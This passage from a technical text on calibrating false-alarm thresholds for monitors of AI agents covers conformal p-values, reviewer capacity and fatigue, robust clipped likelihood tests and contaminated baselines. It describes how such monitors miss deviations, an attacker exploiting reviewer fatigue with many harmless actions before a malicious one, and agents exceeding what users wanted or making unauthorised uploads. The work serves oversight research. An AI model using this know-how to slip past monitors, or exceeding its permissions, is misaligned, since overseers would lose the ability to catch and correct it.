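*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) proves that higher criticism remains optimal in this sense for many distributions other than the normal, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives the same boundary in a different way. These results apply in the limit of a very large number of independent signals, so they give little reason to use the method with ten signals, or with a thousand that all rise when a task is longer. An operator with many internal measurements of a model could add higher criticism as one more detector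 in the smallest-p-value rule, though it would use a share of the budget.

### Choosing a criterion

The operator can make the choice in a fixed order, before looking at the runs that the monitor will judge. Someone who tries ten independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and reports whichever result looks most alarming has an overall false-alarm rate of almost 10 per cent.

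1. List deviations by their effect on the signals, since two very different incidents can have the same effect. The list should include a change in one signal, a change in all of them, and changes that cancel in a sum. For each, write down the smallest size that would matter.
2. If densities for these deviations are available and the weights are credible to within a factor of ten, use the mixture score. Then multiply and divide each weight by ten and recalculate the powers. If some power drops unacceptably, add a floor for that deviation.
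3. If the operator has promised someone a minimum power, use the maximin test with an explicit margin, and inspect the least favourable weights. When nearly all the weight is on one deviation, see how much power a slightly lower guarantee would gain against the others.
4. If neither the weights nor a margin is defensible, use the most stringent test over the list, unless the list contains a serious deviation that every test finds hard to detect.
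5. If there are no usable densities, combine a few dissimilar detectors by their smallest p-value. Begin with a small share for each detector that covers an otherwise neglected kind of deviation, because the first tenth of the budget may achieve most of what the whole budget would.
6. Tabulate the power of the chosen test, and of one or two rivals, against every deviation on the list. Discard any test that a rival matches everywhere and beats somewhere.

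The generalised likelihood ratio can replace the mixture in this order when the size or direction of a change is unknown but there are few unknown quantities. An operator who has only logs of normal runs will usually have to go straight to the fifth step, and can estimate the powers for the sixth by adding artificial shifts to the signals of those runs.

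## Setting the number from false alarms and review capacity

After choosing a score, the operator must decide how high it has to be to raise an alarm. If the operator knew what the deviation looked like, how often it occurred and how serious each kind of error was, a short calculation would give the best threshold. Usually most of that is unknown, so the operator has to set the threshold based on how many false alarms they can handle.

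### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of runs deviate, that a false alarm costs $c_F$, and that a missed deviation costs $c_M$ more than one the monitor catches. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a run with signals $x$ is deviating are $\pi p_1(x)$ to $(1-\pi)p_0(x)$. An alarm is the cheaper choice when the expected cost of staying silent, which is proportional to $\pi p_1(x)c_M$, is at least the expected cost of a needless review, $(1-\pi)p_0(x)c_F$. The operator should therefore raise an alarm when

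$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and the right side is now a definite number rather than whatever value gives the maximum allowed false-alarm rate.

The operator can estimate $p_0$ from past runs and $c_F$ from the reviewers' wages. The other three inputs are missing. Keevers (2020) points out in *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* that someone with only normal data knows neither the distribution of the anomalies nor their frequency. The cost of a miss is also unknown, because it depends on what the agent did.

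The cutoff depends heavily on how much a miss costs relative to a review. If one run in 10,000 deviates, the deviation raises one known signal by 4, and a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, then a run is worth reviewing once its likelihood ratio reaches 200, which happens when the signal reaches 3.32. At 10,000 runs a day, that cutoff produces about four false alarms a day and catches 75 per cent of deviations. If a miss costs 5,000 times as much as a review, the cutoff drops to 2.17, and the monitor produces about 150 false alarms a day and catches 97 per cent of deviations. Few operators could say which ratio is closer to the truth for an unauthorised upload.

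*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns penalties to the errors of a guard that decides which actions of a coding agent need human approval. The penalty is 1 for escalating a safe action to a person, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. On 125 hand-labelled actions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest average penalty. Turan notes that this result depends on the ratio of 50 to 1, which he chose himself. It depends just as much on the mix of actions, since 83 of the 125 were dangerous. On that set, the average penalty per action is 0.58 for escalating everything and 14.5 for allowing everything. If only one action in 10,000 needed blocking and the rest were safe, the average would be 1 for escalating everything and 0.005 for allowing everything.

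When $p_1$ is missing, operators commonly treat every possible reading as equally likely under a deviation, which amounts to flagging the least probable runs. Keevers tested this assumption on detectors trained on images of handwritten digits. The detectors recognised uniformly random images as anomalies almost perfectly but had limited ability to recognise realistic anomalies. An operator who used random noise to stand in for misbehaviour would similarly overestimate how well a detector works.

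### A budget from review capacity

The operator does know how many alarms people can review. If agents complete 10,000 runs a day and the reviewers can read 50 of them properly, the false-alarm budget is

$$\alpha = \frac{50}{10{,}000} = 0.005.$$

This is an average, so the number of false alarms would exceed 50 on nearly half of all days even if the runs were independent. Alarms left over from busy days would accumulate. An operator who wants to stay within 50 on about 95 per cent of days should set $\alpha$ to 0.004. (The examples below keep 0.005.)

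The false-alarm budget has to be stated in the same unit that the monitor judges. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks individual actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they take effect. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. That would meet a budget of 0.5 per cent per call, but if a run included 100 checked calls and the errors were independent, about 33 per cent of normal runs would contain at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure, but finding out by how much requires counting false alarms by run.

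The budget also depends on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. The system stops the agent and involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The operator can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than if someone had to spend half an hour on each one.

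Automatic checks can reduce the number of alarms people must review. The classifier's fast first stage blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless calls. A slower second stage re-examines only the calls the first stage blocks, which brings that rate down to 0.4 per cent. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second stage could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. An operator who builds such a pipeline should apply the review budget to the alarms left after the last stage, since those are the ones people have to read.

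### Reviewers who get tired

If the threshold assumes fifty reviews a day, reviewers should be able to do all fifty carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with the coding agent and had to approve its commands. Once per session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also trying to get other work done, and people whose whole job is to read alarms would presumably do better. Still, the fall in the rejection rate is a good reason not to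 assume that the hundredth review is as careful as the tenth.

Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. The next table applies this model, with a capacity of 50 reviews, to the ten-signal example. The score is the largest absolute signal, the deviation raises one signal by 4, and the deviating run is equally likely to appear anywhere in the day's queue.

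| False alarms a day | Power of the monitor | Average reliability of the reviewer | Deviations flagged and recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor catch more misbehaviour, but it can make the monitor and its reviewers catch less between them. Turan found the same pattern for his guard. With a capacity of 50, 39 per cent of dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything, compared with 22 per cent at the best escalation rate of 72 per cent. He stresses that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment clearly did.

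An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. In another of Turan's simulations, the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the malicious action came after 50 harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, the reviewer approved the malicious one 40 per cent of the time. When it escalated 26 per cent, the reviewer always caught the malicious action, although this protection began to fail when around 100 harmless actions came first.

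### From the budget to a threshold

To turn the budget into a threshold, the operator needs normal runs that were not used to build the score. The score will rate the runs it was built on as more normal than new ones, so a threshold based on them will be too low. It is enough to split the available normal runs in half. The operator uses the first half to calculate the averages and standard deviations and to train any detectors, and the second half, the calibration set, to set the threshold.

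The operator scores each of the $n$ calibration runs and sets the threshold near the top 0.5 per cent of those scores. The conformal p-value does this exactly, with allowance for the size of the sample. For a new run with score $s$, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } s}{n+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$. With 1,999 calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.005$, at most nine of them may score as high as the new run, so the new run has to beat the tenth-highest calibration score.

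*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works for any score, including the output of a model that nobody understands. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that if the new run is normal, every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that it ranks among the top ten of 2,000 is exactly 0.005. (Ties can only make false alarms rarer.) The signals may be skewed, long-tailed or correlated, so the operator no longer needs to assume normal distributions, as in the ten-signal example.

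Exchangeability can still fail. A calibration set of 600 runs made up of 30 attempts at each of 20 tasks carries much less information than 600 runs on separate tasks. The assumption also fails if the calibration runs are out of date or include misbehaviour. The guarantee covers one score per run, computed at the end, not repeated checks during the run.

With $n$ calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm budget of 0.005 requires at least 199 runs. With 198, the smallest p-value is 0.00503, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

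A score with too few distinct values can also prevent a monitor from raising alarms. Suppose that a language model rates each run for risk from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 2 per cent of normal runs. No threshold then produces a false-alarm rate between 0 and 2 per cent, so a monitor with a budget of 0.5 per cent can never raise an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests a method for warning of failures while an agent works, had this problem. With a false-alarm budget of 10 per cent, 25 of its 48 experiments produced no alert on any test run, because successful calibration runs reached the highest risk level too often. In the best case, the monitor caught 84 per cent of failures with 8.8 per cent false alarms. Rounding also affected the results. The threshold has to lie just above a calibration score, but an earlier version of the analysis rounded that difference away, so runs tied with that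 score counted as alarms and inflated both false alarms and detections. An operator whose monitor never raises an alarm should therefore check for ties at the top of the scale before concluding that the agents are behaving well.

### What one calibration set can guarantee

The guarantee of 0.005 is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator draws only one set and uses it for thousands of runs. If that set's highest scores happen to be low, the threshold is too low and the monitor produces too many false alarms every day until someone recalibrates it.

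Bates and colleagues show that if the threshold is the $\ell$-th highest of $n$ calibration scores, and the score is continuous, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$. With 199 calibration runs and a threshold at the highest score, the rate averages 0.005 but exceeds that average with probability $0.995^{199} = 0.37$. It exceeds 0.01 with probability 0.14 and 0.015 with probability 0.05. A rate above 0.015 means more than 150 false alarms a day for reviewers who can handle 50.

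In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that at most 5 per cent of its normal cases were above it. Only about half of those thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Estimating the rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, did not help.

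Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold, so that the true rate stays within $\alpha$ with a chosen confidence $1-\delta$. The $\ell$-th highest score is strict enough if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

The left side is the probability that fewer than $\ell$ of the $n$ calibration runs come from the most extreme fraction $\alpha$ of normal behaviour, which is when the $\ell$-th highest score is too low. For the highest score, the condition is simply $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, so the operator needs

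$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.005$ and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 598 runs. The following table compares the two guarantees at $\alpha = 0.005$.

| Calibration runs | Threshold, average guarantee | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.005 | Chance that it exceeds 0.01 | Threshold, 95% confidence | Average false alarms a day at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
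| 199 | highest score | 37% | 14% | none possible | – |
| 598 | 2nd highest | 20% | 2% | highest score | 17 |
| 2,000 | 10th highest | 46% | 0.5% | 5th highest | 25 |
| 10,000 | 50th highest | 48% | almost 0 | 39th highest | 39 |

More data reduces the amount by which the true false-alarm rate exceeds the guaranteed average, but does not make exceeding it less likely, since that chance approaches one half. Bates and colleagues approximate the spread of the true rate, relative to its average, as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, which is about 100 per cent with 199 runs and 14 per cent with 10,000.

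The stronger guarantee has less power because, with 598 runs, it uses only a third of the review capacity on average. If the score is normally distributed and a deviation raises it by 4 standard deviations, power falls from 0.92 to about 0.86. The average guarantee is probably good enough with a few thousand runs if the operator can check the number of alarms after a week and recalibrate. The stronger one is better for a monitor whose alarms stop the agent automatically, or for an operator who has promised a customer a maximum false-alarm rate.

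Both rules assume that the operator fixes $\alpha$ in advance. An operator who may later move the threshold, or who wants to sort alarms by p-value, needs a guarantee that holds for every $\alpha$ simultaneously. Bates and colleagues provide one by enlarging the p-values. With 1,000 calibration runs and 90 per cent confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. *Nonconform*, the software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), offers both kinds of p-value, with a warning that the enlarged ones tend to have less power.

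Sharing one calibration set among many runs causes a further problem when the operator combines their p-values, for example to test whether a whole day's runs are abnormal. Fisher's method, the standard way to do this, is designed for independent p-values, but an unlucky calibration set lowers all the p-values together. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new runs as calibration runs, a Fisher test set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5 per cent. They also derive a corrected test.

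### How many alarms are true

A monitor can keep exactly to its budget and still produce alarms that are nearly all false. If its power is $\beta$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose one run in 10,000 deviates and the power is 0.6. A day of 10,000 runs then produces, on average, 0.6 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about 1.2 per cent of alarms are true. Reviewers would dismiss about 83 alarms for each deviation they found. Even a power of 1 would raise the share of true alarms only to 2 per cent.

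Raising the threshold increases the share of alarms that are true, but the monitor may miss many more deviations. Suppose the score is normally distributed and a deviation shifts its average without changing its spread. Raising the threshold until half of all alarms were true would then reduce the monitor's power from 0.6 to about 0.06. A low share of true alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is too low, since it may only mean that deviations are rare.

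Larger developers need much smaller false-alarm rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, and at most about one per 10,000 runs. Holding false alarms to a rate of 0.0001 takes at least 9,999 calibration runs, or 29,956 for 95 per cent confidence. A company with millions of runs can easily supply that many, but almost anyone else would struggle to.

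In October 2026, Yan, Gao and colleagues examined how many alarms from existing agent monitors are false, in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*. They ran monitors from three families on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, ATBench and TraceSafe, and compared each alarm with the benchmark's label for the run. Of 510 alarms, 239 were false, and the false share ranged from 39.4 to 57.9 per cent across the four combinations of monitor and benchmark. They then ran two of the monitors on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

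| Monitor | Benchmark | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 | ATBench | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| Granite Guardian | ATBench | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| AgentDoG | TraceSafe | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| StepGuard | TraceSafe | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| AgentDoG | Agent-SafetyBench | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |
| Granite Guardian | Agent-SafetyBench | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |

The share of AgentDoG's flags that were false alarms fell from 45 per cent on one benchmark to 9 per cent on another, with no change of version. Some of that drop may come from runs that are easier to judge, but a higher proportion of unsafe runs can produce it alone. If a monitor flags 10 per cent of safe runs and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, 11 per cent of its flags are false alarms when half the runs are unsafe, 53 per cent when a tenth are, and 99.9 per cent when one in 10,000 is. The audit's percentages therefore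 don't predict the share of false alarms in deployment. If deviations are rare there, that share will be higher unless the monitor flags a far smaller proportion of safe runs than it did on the benchmarks.

The audit's other finding, which is more useful for setting a threshold, is that the monitors mostly didn't give false alarms lower risk scores than true ones. Of the 104 alarms with the lowest scores, 50 (48 per cent) were false, compared with 47 per cent overall. Raising the threshold on those monitors would therefore have removed true and false alarms in almost equal proportion. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to put likely false alarms first in the review queue, and 65 of its first 104 were false. The model is still far from reliable, and they recommend using it only to order the queue, not to dismiss alarms.

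Whether an alarm is false can also depend on who labels it. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. It labelled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. This gap suggests that an operator should write down what counts as a false alarm before counting any, although the labels are not human judgements.

### Different kinds of task

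A deployment may include several kinds of normal work. Suppose the score averages 0 for all of them, but its standard deviation is 1 in customer support and 2 in open-ended research. A threshold of 3 then flags 0.13 per cent of normal support runs and 6.7 per cent of normal research runs. If 5 per cent of runs are research, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.46 per cent, which is well within the budget. But research produces 72 per cent of the false alarms, and reviewers may soon learn to dismiss anything from a research agent. If research grows to 20 per cent of runs, the overall rate triples to 1.4 per cent, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

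In an example from Keevers, a detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags nearly every case of a normal sub-class that makes up 3 per cent of the data. A detector that learns what is usual is especially likely to flag rare kinds of normal work as anomalies.

The operator can avoid this by calculating each run's p-value only from calibration runs of the same kind. A p-value then means the same for support and research, so one threshold, $p \le 0.005$, works for both. In raw scores, the cutoff is 2.58 for support and 5.15 for research. The overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.5 per cent however the mix of tasks changes.

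Against a deviation that raises the score by 4, the common cutoff of 3 has a power of 0.84 in support and 0.69 in research, while the separate cutoffs have powers of 0.92 and 0.28. Equal false-alarm rates therefore make the monitor weaker where normal work is most varied. If deviations are equally common in both kinds of run, the separate cutoffs are still close to the best that the budget allows. They catch 89.1 per cent of all deviations. The most powerful rule would catch 89.3 per cent, and it would flag about 0.46 per cent of normal support runs and 1.3 per cent of normal research runs. But an operator who thinks a research agent can do much more damage should give research a larger share of the false alarms, as with the separate detectors in the previous section.

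The kind of task should be determined from the assignment, not from what the agent did. Otherwise a support agent that began searching the web widely might count as a research agent and face the looser cutoff. When nobody recorded the assignment, Keevers proposes comparing the run with every kind of normal work and raising an alarm only if it is abnormal for all of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for every kind of task, whatever the mix of tasks, but it misses any deviation that resembles some other kind of normal work. In his experiment with handwritten digits, the detectors for 7 and 9 could not detect a 1 as an anomaly.

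Calibrating each kind of task separately multiplies the data needed. Each kind requires its own 199 normal runs, or 598 for 95 per cent confidence, so ten kinds require 1,990 or 5,980. The operator can be 95 per cent confident that all ten stay within 0.005 at once by allowing each a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, which takes 1,058 runs per kind. A kind that makes up 1 per cent of 10,000 daily runs supplies 598 in six days, but one that occurs three times a week would take almost four years.

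For rare kinds of run, the operator could subtract the kind's average score from each score, divide by the kind's standard deviation, and pool the results with those of similar kinds. A few dozen runs give usable estimates of the average and standard deviation, but the method assumes that scores differ between kinds only in average and spread. That assumption is least certain in the upper tail, where the threshold lies. Alternatively, people could read every run of a rare kind. A kind with three runs a week would take up less than 1 per cent of a capacity of 50 reviews a day.

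## Allowing for error in the baseline

A threshold set from past runs is reliable only if those runs represent normal behaviour. They may not, because the agent's work has changed, the log is missing some runs, or misbehaving runs were included in the calibration set. An error in the baseline changes the false-alarm rate, whereas a poor guess about the form of misbehaviour only reduces the power to detect it.

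The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. An alarm is an event, so if the distribution of normal behaviour shifts by a distance of $\varepsilon$, the false-alarm rate can rise from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. If agents complete 10,000 runs a day, a shift of 0.01 can therefore raise the rate from 0.001 to 0.011, or from 10 false alarms a day to 110.

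That worst case requires all the changed runs to land above the threshold. It could happen if one normal run in a hundred began using a new reporting tool that sends a burst of requests. Raising the average of a normally distributed score by 0.025 standard deviations also moves the distribution by 0.01, but raises the false-alarm rate only from 0.001 to 0.0011.

Even when the baseline stays the same, few operators know all of it to within 0.01. If runs end in one of 20 equally common outcomes, the shares observed in 2,000 runs differ from the true shares by a distance of about 0.04 on average, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 30,000 runs. This error affects a threshold calibrated on scores less than it affects a likelihood ratio, because calibrating the threshold requires only one tail probability and the ratio requires the full density.

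### Huber's robust test

When a run supplies several independent readings, its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for each reading. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single factor close to zero or extremely large can distort the product. He wanted a test in which a few bad readings could never override the rest.

His construction starts by replacing each hypothesis with a neighbourhood. The baseline $P_0$ becomes the set of all distributions $(1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon H$, where $H$ can be anything, so a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings may be arbitrary. The deviation $P_1$ gets a neighbourhood of the same kind. (Huber also solved the problem for neighbourhoods defined by total-variation distance.)

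The next step is to find the least favourable pair, the member of each neighbourhood that together are hardest to tell apart. In the notation of Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, slightly condensed, their densities are

$$q_0(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\max\!\left(p_0(x), \frac{p_1(x)}{c''}\right), \qquad q_1(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\max\!\left(p_1(x),\, c'\,p_0(x)\right),$$

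where the constants $c' < c''$ make each density add up to one. The baseline's spare probability goes to the readings that most suggest a deviation, until the likelihood ratio there has come down to $c''$. The deviation's spare probability goes to the readings that look most normal, until the ratio there has risen to $c'$.

Dividing one density by the other gives the clipped likelihood ratio

$$\frac{q_1(x)}{q_0(x)} = \max\!\left(c', \min\!\left(c'', \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)\right).$$

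The score is the product of these clipped ratios, and the operator sets the threshold so that $q_0$ produces false alarms at rate $\alpha$. No other baseline in the neighbourhood has a higher false-alarm rate, because a bad reading can raise its ratio only to the cap, and all of $q_0$'s extra readings are already there. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robust inference*, an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this test has the highest minimum power over the deviation's neighbourhood among tests that stay within a false-alarm limit for every baseline in the baseline's neighbourhood.

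### Clipping ten signals

In the earlier example, the diffuse deviation raises each of the ten standardised signals by 1.265. If up to one reading in a hundred may be wrong, the constants are $c'' = 7.3$ and $c' = 0.14$. The score is then the sum of the ten readings, with any reading above 2.20 counted as 2.20 and any reading below $-0.94$ counted as $-0.94$.

Suppose a logging fault counts some tool calls several times, so that one signal reads 9 while the other nine are at their normal average of 0. The faulty reading has a likelihood ratio of about 39,500. The plain sum is 9, above its threshold of 7.36, so the faulty reading alone raises an alarm. The clipped sum is 2.20, far below its threshold of 7.73. With the other signals at 0, four signals would have to be at the cap to raise an alarm.

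| | Plain sum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7.36 | 7.73 |
| False alarms, no bad readings | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, worst case | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Power, diffuse deviation, no bad readings | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Power, diffuse deviation, worst case | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Power, concentrated deviation, no bad readings | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Clipping lowers the power to detect the diffuse deviation by two percentage points when all the readings are sound. It removes most of the sum's already low power to detect the concentrated deviation, which raises a single signal by 4. Clipping treats one extreme signal as a probable fault, but an unauthorised upload may also produce one extreme signal. An operator who clips should therefore keep a separate detector for single extreme readings, with its own share of the allowed false alarms.

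Clipping works here because each run has ten readings and bad readings are rare, so it can't help a monitor that has only one score per run. If a share $\varepsilon$ of normal runs can have any score, they may all score above any given threshold, so no threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below $\varepsilon$. An operator who allows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.005 has to keep the share of such runs below 0.005 by some other means.

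Saha and Ramdas observe that Huber did not explain how to set the cutoff for a chosen $\alpha$. Their version divides each clipped ratio by an upper bound on its expected value over the baseline's neighbourhood, and raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. The false-alarm limit then holds no matter when the operator stops. For the ten signals, this raises the threshold from 7.7 to about 10.0, which lowers the power against the diffuse deviation from 0.93 to about 0.75. An operator who checks a run only once, at the end, would do better with the exact threshold.

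### How much error to allow

If the two neighbourhoods overlap, some distribution counts as both normal and deviating, and no amount of data can separate the two cases. Saha and Ramdas note that total-variation neighbourhoods overlap once $\varepsilon$ reaches half the distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$. A shift of 1.265 in the readings gives a distance of 0.47, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 0.24. A shift of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.04, so an operator who allows an error of 0.02 cannot reliably detect it.

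Rare misbehaviour is even harder to detect when the operator tests runs in batches. If the operator has allowed for one run in a hundred to be odd and only one in a thousand misbehaves, the batch still counts as normal. A test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for every distribution within that allowance will therefore flag such a batch with probability at most $\alpha$.

The operator has to choose $\varepsilon$, because, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out, one cannot estimate it from data when $H$ is unspecified. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) constructed distributions on three outcomes for which a slightly larger $\varepsilon$ requires far more observations. For other such distributions, if a test is calibrated to a slightly too small $\varepsilon$,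 its two error rates add up to nearly 1 as data accumulate, which is no better than tossing a coin. They designed these examples to be awkward, and they also prove that a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ barely changes the number of observations needed. Rounding $\varepsilon$ up still seems safer, because too large a value means collecting more data, while too small a value can make the test useless.

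The kind of error matters as well as its size. Vallinayagam and colleagues also study data with observations selectively missing, where no outcome is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as in the complete data. If a deployed monitor loses about 1 per cent of its records this way, a false-alarm rate of 0.005 can rise only to 0.00505. If the calibration log is missing about 1 per cent of its records instead, those might all be normal runs with high scores, and the true false-alarm rate could be about 0.015.

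### Several acceptable versions of normal

Sometimes the uncertainty is about which of several baselines applies. An agent may run under either of two system prompts, or its supplier may switch between model versions without notice. The baseline is then composite, a set $\mathcal{P}_0$ of distributions that all count as normal, and the false-alarm limit has to hold for each of them:

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_0} P(S \ge t) \le \alpha.$$

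The operator calculates a threshold for each version and uses the highest. Suppose the score is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the first version, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 under the second, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3 under the third. At $\alpha = 0.005$ the thresholds are 2.58, 3.08 and 3.35, so the monitor uses 3.35. While the first version is running, the monitor flags only 0.04 per cent of normal runs, and its power against a shift of 4 is 0.74, compared with 0.92 at that version's own threshold. Recording which version produced each run would recover the lost power, and is usually easier than any statistical remedy.

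When the set is continuous, the operator also needs a single baseline for the likelihood ratio. Saha and Ramdas use the reverse information projection, the member of the set with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the deviation. If the normal average may be anywhere from $-0.5$ to 0.5 and the deviation has an average of 1, the projection is the baseline with an average of 0.5. Each reading then supplies on average a quarter of the evidence it would against a baseline known to be 0, so the monitor needs about four times as many readings. Their method can clip this ratio too, which allows for several versions of normal and a share of bad readings at once.

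A set of possible baselines can also come from sampling error. If the operator estimates the share of runs in each of several categories and puts a lower and an upper limit on each share, the set contains every distribution within those limits. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* derives the least favourable pair for sets of this kind.

### Monitoring against a set of models

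*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, October 2026) applied such bands to behaviour that unfolds step by step. Its baseline gives a set of possible distributions for the next observation after each history. The real process counts as normal if its next-step distribution always lies within that set, even if the distribution's position in the set changes.

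The monitor keeps a running number, its wealth, which starts at 1. Before each step it assigns a payoff to every possible observation, and afterwards it multiplies the wealth by the payoff for the observation that occurred. The payoffs must average at most 1 under every distribution in the set. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and the probability that this ever happens in normal operation is at most $\alpha$.

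The running example is an agent moving along a line of cells. According to the baseline, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but a wind blowing to the right raises the probability for rightward moves to 0.95. A payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure is allowed because its average under the baseline is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$, which is below 1. If the agent always moves right, the wealth grows by about 4.5 per cent a step and reaches 20, the alarm level for $\alpha = 0.05$, after about 67 steps. If the operator had widened the baseline range to between 0.55 and 0.95, the wind would have counted as normal and no valid monitor could have detected it reliably.

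How soon the alarm comes also depends on what information the payoffs can use. With 13 cells and an agent that usually moves left, a monitor given the wind in advance would need about 130 steps to raise the alarm. A monitor that learned every transition separately took 2,100 steps, and one that used the agent's position, and so could pool evidence from all the cells, took 350.

The main experiments covered 925 cases in 23 simulated environments, with 300 trajectories of 10,000 steps in each case and $\alpha = 0.05$. In each of the 148 cases where the environment matched the baseline, fewer than 5 per cent of trajectories had a false alarm. Kurečka and colleagues measured misses on the 210,221 trajectories where a monitor given the true dynamics had raised an alarm. Their monitor, which averages the wealth of 300 betting rules, missed 5.0 per cent of these. Two earlier designs missed 15.8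 and 21.5 per cent.

The environments were Markov chains and grid worlds, with a finite list of states and known bands. Nobody has shown that the method works on language-model agents, whose next message can be almost anything. An operator could try it on a coarse description of behaviour, such as which tool the agent calls next given the previous one. With 20 tools, the operator would need to set limits on 400 probabilities, and the monitor would detect only changes in the order and frequency of calls.

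### Misbehaviour in the calibration set

If an operator treats all runs collected from deployment as normal, the baseline will include any misbehaviour that nobody noticed. Suppose the threshold is set at the top 0.5 per cent of calibration runs, and 0.3 per cent of those runs are high-scoring deviations. The deviations take up three fifths of the places above the threshold, so the monitor flags only about 0.2 per cent of normal runs. The threshold is then too high and the monitor is less likely to catch misbehaviour, but reviewers may think it has improved because, at 10,000 runs a day, they see 20 false alarms instead of 50.

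Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derived a bound that shows when this happens. With $n_0$ normal runs and $n_1$ deviations in the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1 - \alpha - F_1\right),$$

where $F_1$ is the expected share of those deviations that score at or below the threshold. With 1,994 normal runs and six deviations, all above the threshold, the bound is 0.0020. If all six scored low, it would be 0.00502. Deviations in the calibration set can therefore lower the false-alarm rate a great deal but hardly raise it.

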